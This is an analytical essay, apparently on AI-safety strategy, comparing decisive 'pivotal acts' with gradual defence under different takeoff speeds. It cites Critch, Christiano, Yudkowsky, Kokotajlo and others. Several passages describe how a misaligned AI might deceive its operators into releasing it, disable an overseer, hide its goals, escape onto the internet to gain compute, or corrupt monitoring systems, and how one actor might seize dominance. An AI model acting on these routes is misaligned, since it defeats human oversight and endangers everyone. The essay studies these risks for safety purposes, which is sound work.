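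Someone agreed that melting the GPUs once would not be enough, because something would have to stop people from making new ones. An AGI might do this through propaganda, which needn't anger governments, or with tiny machines that kept destroying GPUs and were very hard to eradicate. The first reader thought people would find ways round the machines' definition of a GPU, and had never heard of a decisive act that seemed workable.

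The reply concedes that *A* includes the time needed to keep rivals from recovering after the existing chips are gone. If melting the chips takes a month and preventing a recovery takes another six, *A* is seven months and the act no longer fits within a three-month lead. A less destructive act might avoid this problem. If an AI helped a developer run copies of its best researchers at high speed, the copies could monitor other projects and step in only when one was about to do something dangerous. But they would still need a way to stop a project that refused to cooperate.

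### What planning an act does to the race

Critch thinks that intending to perform a decisive act would do harm long before anybody had an AI that could carry it out. He considers an organisation that plans to shut down all other AGI projects by force. It might wipe their data, destroy their hardware with tiny robots, run mass media campaigns to get them legally shut down, or threaten them until they gave in. It would need employees who could accept a very hostile attitude towards the rest of the world.

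Critch expects such people to work badly with other institutions, which would then stop supporting the organisation. As it grew, its members would come to distrust one another, because a new employee with different opinions might seem likely to abandon the plan. If the group obtained a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut it down or defend themselves. In his second essay he adds that the chief executive would have reason to fear these employees, because people willing to violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good might slip out with a thumb drive and use an AGI against their own employer.

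Rivals would probably find out about the plan as staff changed jobs. They would then fear for their computers, and even for their own safety if an attack on their hardware went wrong. Critch expects them to become more desperate, take more risks and try to get there first. If this cut the lead from three months to three weeks, there would no longer be time for an act that takes a month, so planning the act could prevent it. Critch gives no cases to support these predictions. The effects seem plausible, but their strength would depend on how well the organisation kept its secret and how hard its rivals were already racing.

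Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. But he objects to AGI developers planning to build these tools themselves, partly because an AGI that recommended an attack on hardware might be deceptive.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubted that outsiders would do the job. Gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, has produced frightening results, and people have proposed plenty of rules for it, yet the world has not banned it. He thinks it should be easier to ban than dangerous AI, because everyone knows what a plague looks like and nobody stands to make a fortune from the research. Another reader had heard people suggest campaigning for a ban on it as practice for banning dangerous AI. If that campaign went badly,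 it would be less likely than a campaign about AI to make one political party anti-AI and the other pro-AI.

The example gives some reason to expect regulation to be slow, but Wentworth's objection may go further. If governments would never act, however long they had, then *G* has no end and the lead is always shorter than *G*. A decisive act would then be just as necessary in a slow takeoff as in a fast one. People who defend the act on these grounds rely on a view about governments and don't need to assume a fast takeoff.

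Wentworth also complained that Critch lists the problems of the one-actor plan without comparing it with the alternative. Critch answered that Wentworth kept analysing the act without considering the fear and panic that would precede it. Wentworth accepted that other people would react to the intention to act, but thought that aiming for a unilateral act still raised the chance of carrying one out by "multiple orders of magnitude".

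Neither Wentworth nor Critch gives probabilities, but Wentworth claims that the one-actor route is two orders of magnitude, or 100 times, more likely to work. Since no probability can exceed 100%, the route through governments would need to have at most a 1% chance of success. Anyone who gives it 10% can't agree with him, even if they think the developer acting alone is certain to succeed. He could still prefer the one-actor route if it were only twice as likely to work, but the drawbacks Critch raises would then matter much more. A plan that is more likely to be completed also isn't necessarily safer, because the AI may complete it and then do something else.

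### Whether many actors could be quick enough

In his second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch argues that it would be safer for many institutions and states to share the work, because they could do it piece by piece instead of changing the whole world at once. He thinks it would also be easier, because no group would alarm the others by preparing to change the world alone, and no laboratory would have to recruit people who think like villains. He does not predict that humanity will solve the coordination problems involved.

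A commenter who defended decisive acts replied that "something more local, discrete, and act-like will be necessary", even if it was less extreme than melting all the GPUs. The commenter worried that each additional actor or layer would make a plan's flaws harder to spot, and that design by committee would slow down projects that might otherwise have worked. Safety-conscious developers would already be slower than reckless ones, so unnecessary steps could leave them too little time to align their systems.

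The commenter also distinguished two meanings of "safer". A policy can make the people who adopt it less likely to cause a disaster, or it can make a disaster less likely overall. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, American regulators prevented the use of some tests, which reduced the harm from faulty tests but did much more harm by limiting testing. Similarly, cautious developers who rule out decisive acts may reduce their own chance of causing a disaster but raise the chance that somebody else does. Critch's proposal is safer in the first sense, but he needs it to be safer in the second as well.

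But the commenter's own timeline does not clearly show that a decisive act is necessary. The commenter expects an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of a group working out how to build one, unless an act or a process finishes first. Three years would be long enough for the 24 months of hardening in the example above. To conclude that only an act can work, the commenter must also believe that a many-actor process would take longer than a few years, or that it would fail however long it had.

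Another reader traced the dispute to two assumptions. People who favour decisive acts tend to doubt that many small actions can smoothly change the world's course, and to think disaster very likely if nothing drastic happens. If the risk of disaster is high enough, even a very uncertain gamble can look attractive. The commenter agreed with this in general but saw the act as a specific solution to a specific problem rather than a gamble, and the question was whether anything else would solve it.

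The two plans might also work together. If several governments had spent ten years installing a shutdown system like the one Critch imagines, they might need only a day to decide to use it and switch off a rogue project. That single step would be quick enough for a fast takeoff, and no AI developer would have to take it. It would still involve the coercion that Yudkowsky objected to, and the governments would have to recognise a dangerous project in time. They would also have to do most of the work before takeoff began, when the danger was least visible.

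In the discussion of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Scott Alexander argued that if a developer finds it could build an AI capable of destroying all competing projects, it should conclude that takeoff is probably fast and that its rivals are close behind, even if it had expected a slow takeoff. It should also conclude that regulation has been inadequate, since regulation did not stop it from getting that far. A decisive act makes most sense under these conditions. But the developer may be relying on the AI's own account of what it can safely do, and a misaligned AI that needed its operators to release it would have a strong reason to tell them it was ready.

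## Why a slow takeoff favours many small improvements

Christiano doubts that any developer will suddenly find itself able to build an AI that could destroy all competing projects. He argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that before AI can easily overpower humanity with tiny machines, other AI systems will either have killed people in more boring ways or have greatly advanced human research. He therefore calls the idea of a decisive act misguided, and thinks the search for one gives people an unrealistic picture of the future and of what AI companies should do.

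Christiano also thinks advocates of a decisive act are too quick to give up on ordinary politics. Suppose a developer wants to limit who can own powerful computers. It could campaign for laws and treaties, or it could build an AI strong enough to impose the limit on every government. Yudkowsky thinks building that AI would carry an overwhelming risk of killing everyone. Christiano grants that laws this strict would be unusual in history, but he gives them a much higher chance than Yudkowsky gives human survival. Preferring to build the AI would require extreme confidence about how governments behave, and Christiano doesn't think Yudkowsky knows enough about them to justify it.

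Christiano's alternative is for aligned AI systems to reduce the danger in three ways, none of which has to be decisive. They can advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up the "free energy" that a misaligned AI would need to grow explosively.

### Help with alignment research

Researchers come up with ideas, find problems with them and change them. Christiano expects AI to help a little with each of these tasks well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can do that, he thinks it will also be able to speed up alignment research greatly.

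But if alignment has more work left, AI has to speed it up more than it speeds up the research that leads to dangerous AI. Suppose that at today's pace alignment needs ten more years of work and a dangerous AI needs four. If AI doubles the pace of both, the dangerous AI arrives after two years and the alignment solution after five. For alignment to finish first, its speedup would have to be more than 2.5 times as large. Developers could achieve some of this by giving alignment a larger share of their AI labour. In late 2022 Christiano guessed that alignment would get between 5% and 50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risk looked.

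People also have to be able to tell good AI research from bad. Yudkowsky doubts that they could, but Christiano thinks checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field. He also says developers will train these systems mainly to do research, so the systems will probably become better at research than at manipulating the people who check it. There is some evidence for both views in mathematics. Checking a proof usually takes far less time than finding one, but the flaw in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem went unnoticed for eleven years. A slow takeoff might not last that long, and a flaw that an AI hid deliberately could be harder to find than Kempe's honest mistake.

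### Demonstrating the danger

In 2022 Christiano described an experiment that he thought would persuade the leading AI companies to slow down. Researchers would train an AI in a contained setting where an overseer corrects it whenever it cheats, but where a clever enough AI could disable the overseer. The AI would behave well until it was clever enough, then disable the overseer on its first attempt. This would harm nobody, but anyone who had taken the AI's good behaviour as proof of good intentions would have to reconsider.

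Aligned AI systems could help researchers design such experiments and repeat them on many models. Christiano thought the results would matter because the companies' main objection to slowing down was that existing systems posed hardly any risk, which he agreed was true at the time. But he didn't expect this to delay development for long. He guessed that concern about AI would add three to six months if the danger looked significant but subtle, and one to two years in a typical bad case.

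### Using up the free energy

Christiano borrows the term "free energy", which in physics means energy available to do work, for the unused opportunities that a misaligned AI could exploit. Suppose such an AI escapes onto the internet and wants more computers and money. If the world's software still has many undiscovered flaws, the AI can break into other machines quickly. If few others are using AI to write software or trade, it can also earn a lot by being early. But if aligned AI systems have already repaired the flaws and taken the profitable work, the escaped AI must compete with them for whatever is left.

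An AI that starts with a millionth of the world's computing power must double its share 19 times to control just over half. If each doubling takes a week, that takes less than five months. If better security and competition stretch each doubling to a year, it takes 19 years, and people have many more chances to notice the AI and shut it down.

A commenter on *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* gave three reasons why aligned AI might leave much of the free energy untouched. People may not trust even an aligned AI to run their nuclear weapons systems or hack into their enemies', whereas an escaped AI wouldn't wait for permission. Laws and disagreements may also block a defence. If the only protection against self-replicating machines were to release other machines that harmed wildlife and crossed borders, countries might never agree to it. A misaligned AI may also want something that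 no human wants, such as removing the oxygen from the atmosphere, so nobody else will have used up the opportunity.

The last reason is the most serious, because competition does little to restrain an AI that only needs to destroy, even if it restrains one that needs to grow. Running a power grid profitably is a different task from protecting it against sabotage. Byrnes (2022) concludes in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that good AGIs would often fail to protect the world from bad ones, and that better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society probably wouldn't solve the problem. He thinks the only feasible solutions may be extreme ones, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI.

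*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that defenders generally must protect many weak points, while an attacker needs only one. But it also considers whether AI could shift the balance towards defence in some fields, which would make people less dependent on a global pause. Software looks like the best candidate, because a patch, once written, can go to every computer that runs the program, whereas vaccines have to reach people one at a time.

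### A year gained for every year

One of Christiano's readers compared his approach to an idea from research on ageing. If medicine added more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, they might put off death from old age indefinitely without a cure. Christiano suggested that modest measures might work similarly for AI, such as slightly reducing the resources alignment requires and slightly slowing unaligned AI. He thought people could plausibly gain more than one year of delay per year this way, even without AI's help.

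Suppose the danger lies *D* years off and each year of effort postpones it by *d* years. During the first *D* years, people gain another *dD* years. During those they gain *d*²*D*, and so on. If *d* is less than 1, the danger arrives after

*D* × (1 + *d* + *d*² + ...) = *D* / (1 − *d*) years.

If *D* is 4 and *d* is 0.5, the danger arrives after 8 years. If *d* is 0.9, it arrives after 40 years. If *d* is 1, it never arrives, because every year that passes adds another year of delay. When *d* is close to 1, two people who disagree slightly about how well the measures work could disagree by decades about when the danger comes.

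People only need to postpone the danger until they solve alignment. If the solution takes *T* years, *D* / (1 − *d*) must be at least *T*, so *d* must be at least 1 − *D*/*T*. If the danger is 4 years away and the research takes 10 years, *d* must be at least 0.6. If AI cuts the research to 5 years without bringing the danger closer, 0.2 is enough. Christiano likewise wrote that people might not need a long delay to find solutions.

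He himself estimates that concern about the danger would delay AI development by well under a year per year. A total delay of one to two years would move a danger from 4 years away to 5 or 6, giving a *d* between 0.2 and 0.33. Concern is not the only source of delay, but if it were, people would need to solve alignment within about six years.

### Risk that falls every year

Modest measures can also make a catastrophe less likely in each year that dangerous AI exists. The chance of surviving several years is the product of the chances of surviving each one, so survival depends mostly on whether the yearly risk falls.

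| Years | Survival if the risk stays at 10% | Survival if the risk falls by a third each year | Survival if it falls by a third each year, but never below 2% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 76% | 76% |
| 10 | 35% | 74% | 69% |
| 20 | 12% | 73% | 56% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 73% | 31% |
| No limit | 0% | 73% | 0% |

If the risk stays at 10% a year, the chance of surviving ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If it starts at 10% and falls by a third each year, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 73%. Six new measures a year, each removing only 7% of the remaining risk, would reduce it by slightly more than a third. These numbers are invented, but they show how small improvements could prevent a disaster rather than only delay it.

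### What a slow takeoff contributes

The calculation depends on people improving their defences about as quickly as the danger arrives. Suppose takeoff is so fast that the risk starts at 10% a month instead of 10% a year, while people still need a year to cut it by a third. The chance of long-term survival drops from 73% to less than 5%, even though the measures are as good as before.

A slow takeoff gives researchers more time with AI that is capable but still correctable. If that period lasts three years, they can use several generations of AI and check much of its work, but if it lasts two weeks, they may have to trust results that nobody has had time to understand.

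A slow takeoff also gives more failures time to become visible. Christiano expects to see them partly because developers constantly train AI to do impressive things. An AI that hid its abilities would do worse in training, so training would tend to select against hiding them. This is a fairly good answer to the worry that AI will conceal its abilities, but it is less reassuring about an AI that shows its abilities and conceals its goals.

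Finally, people need time to adopt the measures. Suppose the measures have no effect for the first 18 months, while companies install them and legislators pass laws. If the danger is four years off, two and a half years remain when they start to work. With *d* at 0.5, the danger then arrives after 1.5 + 2.5/0.5 = 6.5 years, rather than 8. If the danger is only a year off, the measures don't delay it at all, so in a fast takeoff only the measures people adopted beforehand help.

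Christiano may have become less confident that there will be so much time. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reported a recent conversation in which Christiano gave only a 40% chance that takeoff would be slow by his own economic test. The report is second-hand, and a takeoff could fail his test and still last a year or two. But even in 2022 he saw a real chance that only months would pass between AI's first large effects and an unrecognisable world.

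### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's objection to the AI that opened borders applies to profitable products too. A company that sold a superhuman translator for six months before somebody built AGI would make a lot of money, and then "everyone still dies".

He is right that the translator would do little to solve alignment or slow other developers, and that its profits might attract investment that brought the danger closer. But Christiano's case rests on AI that does alignment research, provides evidence of the danger and strengthens the world's defences. The translator example doesn't show why those uses would fail too.

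Yudkowsky expected that if developers noticed the warning signs and backed off to align their AI, they would fail and somebody else would go ahead. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* recalls his view that even a joint halt by all the powerful actors "just delays this time limit - it does not lift it", unless progress in both computer hardware and software stops everywhere.

In terms of the formula, Yudkowsky thinks that *d* will stay below 1 and that *T* is very large. If alignment needed 100 years of work and the danger were 4 years off, *d* would have to be at least 0.96. Since he also expects alignment work on weaker systems to transfer poorly to stronger ones, a slow takeoff would hardly change his conclusion. The argument from slow takeoff to gradual strengthening therefore also needs the premise that people can make enough progress on alignment in the time they gain.

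It is hard to say in advance whether they can. Lawfare's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, lists three questions the book leaves unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI.

### Whether institutions would react

Christiano predicted in his 2018 essay that by the time AI became incredibly powerful, crazy things would already be happening and everyone would probably be freaking out. Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that the world was freaking out about Covid too, yet American regulators still moved slowly and nobody was scrambling to build more vaccine factories now that rich countries had most of what they needed. He thought Christiano was imagining that other people would react to a crisis as Christiano himself would.

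Christiano concedes much of this. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to the challenge of a new problem with very high stakes, and he has been less hopeful since Covid. He also doesn't expect strong agreement about the danger until AI already poses a meaningful risk of catastrophe each year.

One commenter on *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* drew a more hopeful lesson from the pandemic. Early responses ranged from very poor in the United States to quite competent in Taiwan, and several other countries, including Vietnam and Iceland, also acted mostly sensibly at first. Another commenter thought Covid was the easier problem because governments had experience of similar diseases, masks were cheap and a virus can't plan. The first commenter replied that governments could take AI more seriously because, unlike Covid, it might threaten their power.

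The fact that some countries respond better than others is less reassuring for AI than for Covid. Taiwan could protect its people from a virus even when other countries failed to, but it couldn't protect them from a superintelligence built elsewhere. The outcome could therefore depend more on the least careful country with the necessary chips than on the best-governed one.

Soares argues in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* that even a visible disaster would do little to improve policy. Like Wentworth, he uses gain-of-function research as his example. In 2014 the United States paused federal funding for some of these experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2021), the government replaced the pause in 2017 with a required review of risks and benefits, and was still funding such experiments in the second year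 of the Covid pandemic.

The government did become less tolerant of gain-of-function research later. *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, in The New Atlantis, describes President Trump preparing a crackdown years after the pandemic began. If AI were four years from becoming dangerous and governments took five years to act, their rules would come too late. Covid is an imperfect test of Soares's claim, because people still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory. But a failure involving AI might be just as ambiguous. *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that clear warnings are unlikely and that people are already ignoring many unclear ones, such as AI models that cheated on programming problems or pretended to be aligned.

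Companies can react faster than governments, as OpenAI did with its partial two-week pause in 2026. But even if every developer stopped completely for two weeks a year, *d* would be only about 0.04, which would postpone a danger four years away by about two months. Such pauses would help much more if developers used them to fix something that made every later year safer.

### Stopping short of safety

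People could also make real progress and then get stuck. In the last column of the table, the yearly risk falls from 10% to 2%, but the chance of surviving fifty years is still only 31%, and it keeps falling after that. Gradual strengthening must eventually either keep the risk shrinking towards zero or bring the dangerous period to an end.

One reader told Christiano that such a state would have to protect the world from any AI that began to grow faster than everyone else, and that every proposal for reaching it looked more like a decisive act than a series of small improvements. The final result may look like a decisive act, but many people can still build it in stages. Christiano replied that measures to make alignment cheaper or to slow down unaligned AI needn't look like decisive acts, though he did not show that they would be enough.

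Using many different measures makes progress less likely to stall when one fails. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill says that Yudkowsky and Soares come closer than he does to relying on a single measure. He prefers to try everything that might help, including slowing the period in which AI rapidly improves itself.

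How well this works depends on whether the measures fail for different reasons. Suppose that without any protection there is a 10% yearly risk of catastrophe, and that each of five independent measures would stop 40% of the catastrophes that reached it. The risk falls to 10% × 0.6⁵, or about 0.8%. But if a fifth of the catastrophes involve an AI that can defeat all five measures in the same way, for instance by corrupting the other AI systems that run them, the risk can't fall below 2%, however many measures of the same kind people add. They would do better to look for one that doesn't rely on those systems.

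### Signs that the risk is falling

Survival is poor evidence that the yearly risk is falling. In the table, people have a 90% chance of surviving the first year whether or not the risk later falls. If a constant 10% risk and a risk that falls by a third each year looked equally likely at the start, then after ten years without a catastrophe the falling risk is only about twice as likely as the constant one.

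Counting smaller incidents is more useful but can mislead. The number may rise because developers are looking harder, or fall because AI has become better at hiding what it does. In a better test, one team of researchers would give a model a hidden aim, and another team would try to find it without knowing what it is. If the second team found a larger share of these aims in each new generation of models, even as the models became better at concealment, there would be good reason to think that detection methods were keeping up. For the risk to the world to fall, every leading developer would also have to use those methods and act on the results.

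A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* thinks the trend is currently in the wrong direction, and reads Anthropic's published assessments as giving less and less justified assurance that its models are aligned. The company's methods rely on its models being unable to hide their misalignment, which is harder to assume as they grow more capable. The essay's author had not read the documents but thought this very possible. Christiano's approach needs the opposite trend, in which developers have better grounds for trusting each new model than they had for the weaker one before it.

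## Whether a slow takeoff can still give one actor dominance

Gradual strengthening also needs power to stay roughly balanced while people build the world's defences. If one company or country became able to overrule everyone else partway through, the result would depend on its goals, or those of its AI. Many people assume that a slow takeoff prevents this, because rivals would have years to catch up and no project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined.

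Kokotajlo (2019) disputed this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He accepted Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would become able to take over the world. He thought a project with an aligned AI might use this power to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects, which would be a fairly mild decisive act.

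### Thirty years ahead

In chess, a player whose Elo rating is 400 points above another's wins about 90% of the time. Kokotajlo used the same scale to guess that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. If a lead of 30 years was enough to conquer the world in the industrial era, he reasoned, then three years should be enough when progress is ten times as fast, and about four months when a hundred times as fast.

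One reader thought the German army would have run out of fuel, because European industry in 1910 could not have supplied it. The same reader mentioned Afghanistan, where the United States had a technological lead of roughly this size and still suffered a political defeat. Kokotajlo agreed about Afghanistan but wasn't sure what it implied for AI.

Another reader pointed out that 30 years might be enough for a large country but not for an AI project with a hundred-thousandth of the world's income. Kokotajlo, who said he was no historian and was guessing at the numbers, replied that Cortés had an even smaller share of Mexico's income and population when he landed, and ruled the country three years later.

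The role of speed is easier to see in a formula. Let *L* be the leader's lead and *τ* the time that capability takes to double. If the follower is on the same path but *L* behind, the leader is

2^(*L*/*τ*)

times as capable. A six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Size still matters, since a company that does 64 times as much with each dollar but has only 1% of its rivals' resources is weaker than they are.

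But if the lead shrinks from six months to half a month, in proportion to the doubling time, the ratio stays at 1.4. So the danger depends on whether leads get shorter as progress speeds up.

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a slow takeoff could still give one actor dominance. In his toy model, each project can use every public discovery as well as its own secret ones, so the leader doesn't have to outpace the rest of the world combined. He expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly, since people would still do most of the leaking and spying. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union made its first bomb four years after the United States. He also thought that a project could live on its investors' money for about five years without selling anything that rivals could copy.

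### The mistake

Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in January 2021, in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He first restated it in a stronger form. Leads of four months to three years are fairly common in technology, and a leader can keep one by hoarding its ideas, attracting the best staff and lobbying for rules that slow its competitors. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but it had to guard a whole economy for decades, whereas an AI company would have to guard one organisation for a few years.

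He then explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 30 secret ideas and its follower discovers 10 ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the follower discovers 100 ideas a year and closes the same gap in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secret ideas.

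Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one started three seconds earlier, it stays three seconds ahead, even as the distance between them grows. This happens if all projects keep all their ideas secret. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance then grows only slightly, and the lead in time shrinks dramatically.

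The formula can also account for progress that comes from outside a project's own secret work. Let *h* be the fraction of each project's progress that comes from its own secret work. Suppose that *h* stays constant, that progress is proportional to the ideas a project can use, and that each doubling of capability takes the same number of ideas. If progress becomes 12 times as fast, the leader's stock of extra ideas grows by a factor of 12^*h*, but the leader needs 12 times as many extra ideas to keep the same lead in time. Its lead is therefore multiplied by 12^(*h* − 1). The table starts with a six-month lead and a doubling time that falls from a year to a month.

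| Progress from a project's own secret work | Lead that remains (months) | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 0.6 | 1.6 times |
| 30% | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
| 50% | 1.7 | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 4.7 | 26 times |
| 100% | 6 | 64 times |

If 10% of progress happens in secret inside each project, as in Kokotajlo's example, a twelvefold acceleration hardly changes the balance between leader and follower. A large advantage appears only if most progress is secret.

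He agreed with a reader that the flaw left the main claim intact, but said his argument now led to nearly the opposite conclusion. A strong automatic force makes dominance unlikely to the extent that many projects share in the progress. He did not, however, come to believe that a slow takeoff rules out dominance.

A takeoff could also last for years and be very uneven. Kokotajlo thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably be enough to give a single corporation a decisive advantage. The table gives this claim less support, since a leader with 30% ends up only about twice as capable as its follower, but a corporation that started with 30% might not stay at 30%. He also pointed out that a corporation need not defeat the American government in a war if it can take the government over from inside, through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery".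 He usually imagines that AIs have already taken over the corporation.

### Compounding and trade

A similar dispute arose in 2022 in the comments on Christiano's essay. The reader who thought any adequate protection would look like a decisive act worried about compounding. This reader argued that in a very fast-moving world, small differences in growth produce huge differences in power, and a system can increase its abilities faster than its innovations spread to others.

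Suppose one actor doubles its power every 10 months and the rest of the world every 12. After two years, the actor's power relative to the rest of the world has grown by about 32%. If both grow ten times as fast, the actor completes 24 doublings in two years and the rest of the world completes 20, so the actor's relative power grows by a factor of 16.

Another reader answered that nobody can easily keep growing faster than everyone else, because growth depends on trade and both sides share the gains from trade. Tesla's revenue grew by an average of 50% a year for ten years, but it started with a tiny share of the car market. The fast-growing East Asian economies slowed down once they were about as rich as other developed countries. If an actor with 1% of the world's wealth makes a deal that gives each side a gain equal to that 1%, it doubles its wealth while the rest of the world grows by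 about 1%. Once it has half of the wealth, a deal with the same gains makes both sides grow by 2%. An actor that refuses to trade can keep its gains to itself, but it must then make everything it needs.

Christiano agreed that small differences add up over many doublings, but thought the argument from unequal growth to the need for a decisive act was missing several steps. If the worry was only concentration of power, the remedies would look like "normal boring stuff like corporate governance". The reader was assuming much more about the danger from misaligned AI. A decisive act would be necessary only if the fast-growing system were misaligned or in bad hands, and if measures to make alignment easier or slow down unaligned AI failed.

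The trade argument also may not hold for a country or bloc with more than half of world output. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay by Tom Davidson, considers economies whose growth rate rises as they get bigger. Such a country or bloc could then leave the others behind by refusing to trade. A country with only a quarter of world output could not, because the others could trade among themselves and grow faster with the remaining three quarters. The United States has about a quarter today, but a country's share can grow, as Britain's did eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and the United States and its allies together already have over half.

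A single company would find this much harder. In Davidson's example, it has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the world in nine months, the company would have to double its factories and robots every month, which would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI. He later came to think faster doubling was more plausible, because the company would have much better AI by the time it mattered, but he would still bet against the company succeeding.

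### Whether copying speeds up too

Davidson doubts dominance mainly because rivals can copy the technology. American companies would earn the most by having their AI work with factories and workers in other countries, so the new robots might be built in Germany, where engineers could study them. The American government could forbid this, but its companies would then have to give up a lot of money.

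Kokotajlo disagreed in the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, arguing that people would take as long as ever to dissect a new product and work out how to make it. If the leader was progressing at 100 times the normal speed, the product would be obsolete before they finished. Davidson asked why AI would speed up invention without also speeding up copying, which is easier because the copier has clues. Davidson had been imagining powerful AI on both sides, while Kokotajlo had been imagining superintelligence on one side and people, or much weaker AI, on the other.

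So they disagreed mainly about how much weaker the follower's AI would be. Davidson estimated that in *AI 2027*, a very fast scenario that Kokotajlo helped write, a six-month lead would amount to about a millionfold difference in effective computing power. He conceded that copying might then be too slow. But he expected software progress to level off eventually, after which the followers would have roughly equal AI. If building the new industries took many more years, they might still catch up. Kokotajlo expected the leader to have more than half of the useful economy by then, and to have found ways to hold its rivals back.

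After this exchange, the original inference looks stronger for a very slow takeoff than for a fast one. Followers can keep up by copying if capability doubles every year and their AI is nearly as good as the leader's. They could still fall behind if a takeoff that lasts for years includes a period of rapid doubling.

Even a very large lead may not give an actor dominance. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either, because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this, but thought a sufficiently large technological advantage would eventually let the leader destroy its rivals' weapons before they could use them.

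In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that after a breakthrough, the leader needs time to turn it into enough power to control everyone, while its rivals need only enough power to resist. The United States had the first atomic bombs but did not gain control of the world with them.

### A decisive act among near-equals

A decisive act becomes more dangerous when rivals can fight back. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that an AGI in a realistically slow takeoff could not build tiny machines to melt every GPU. It would have to sabotage other projects by hacking their computers, then watch the world closely to stop new ones. This could fail or escalate to nuclear war. The author at first doubted that the people in charge would dare to try it, but concluded after discussing the essay with readers that the first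 groups to control AGI would probably try it before others caught up, even if it was risky. Waiting until more actors had AGI might require even more violence.

The author also sees danger if nobody acts. More and more people will control AGIs that can improve themselves, and any of them could order one to hide, grow stronger and attack. Whoever attacks first probably wins. More ethical people would hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the first to attack might well be the worst of them. That attack could end the danger from rival AIs but leave a tyrant in permanent control.

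The risk of an attack depends heavily on the number of actors. If each has an independent 2% chance per year of ordering an attack, the chance that at least one does so within a year is about 10% with five actors and 64% with fifty. The author thinks people could survive for a while with a handful of AGIs under different governments, and hopes those governments would jointly declare a moratorium and enforce it with as little force as possible. That would be a decisive act by several actors, who would have to agree on it while they were still few.

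How much the leader gains from a small advantage depends on the kind of conflict. Eli Tyre's *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* imagines a battle between two drone fleets, each run by an AI, where one AI is 1.5 times as smart as the other. If a fleet's strength is intelligence multiplied by the number of drones, the less intelligent side needs 1.5 times as many drones to match the other. If strength rises with the fourth power of intelligence, it needs about five times as many. Tyre argues that the more intelligence outweighs material resources, the more necessary it is to act before rivals can.

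The same reasoning gives the follower a motive to strike. A country that expects its rival to go from 1.4 times as capable to 64 times has the best chance of winning if it strikes at the start. It may also misjudge the rival's progress. *Who's Driving?* (2025) warns that states might launch pre-emptive strikes merely because they think a competitor is getting ahead, before anyone has built AGI. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* adds that people will probably recognise the decisive moment only in hindsight, and recommends a shared AI programme under international oversight. Kokotajlo has since moved in a similar direction. In *AI 2040*, a policy roadmap he discussed on a Lawfare podcast, he and his co-authors imagine the United States and China being very open with each other about their AI research to avoid a race.

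This suggests treating takeoff speed and the size of the lead as separate questions. In the table below, a lead is small if it is worth less than one doubling of capability, and large if it is worth several doublings and lasts long enough for the leader to complete a decisive act. With a large lead in a slow takeoff, the leader could perform the act, but it would probably also have time to help others strengthen their defences. Those others would need protection against the leader itself.

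| | Small lead | Large lead |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | Neither strategy has much chance unless people put defences and agreements in place beforehand | A decisive act by the leader, if its AI is aligned |
| **Slow takeoff** | Gradual strengthening, since a decisive act could start a war between near-equals | Gradual strengthening with outside checks on the leader, and a decisive act only if that is failing |

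## What a takeoff of months to a few years implies

Many researchers now expect a takeoff between the fast and slow cases. An intermediate takeoff, lasting from a few months to about three years, would give developers time to find and fix quite a few faults in their AI, but most laws and treaties would come too late. It would also become more important to consider pausing partway through, and having governments take a decisive step so that no single laboratory has to.

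### How long takeoff may last

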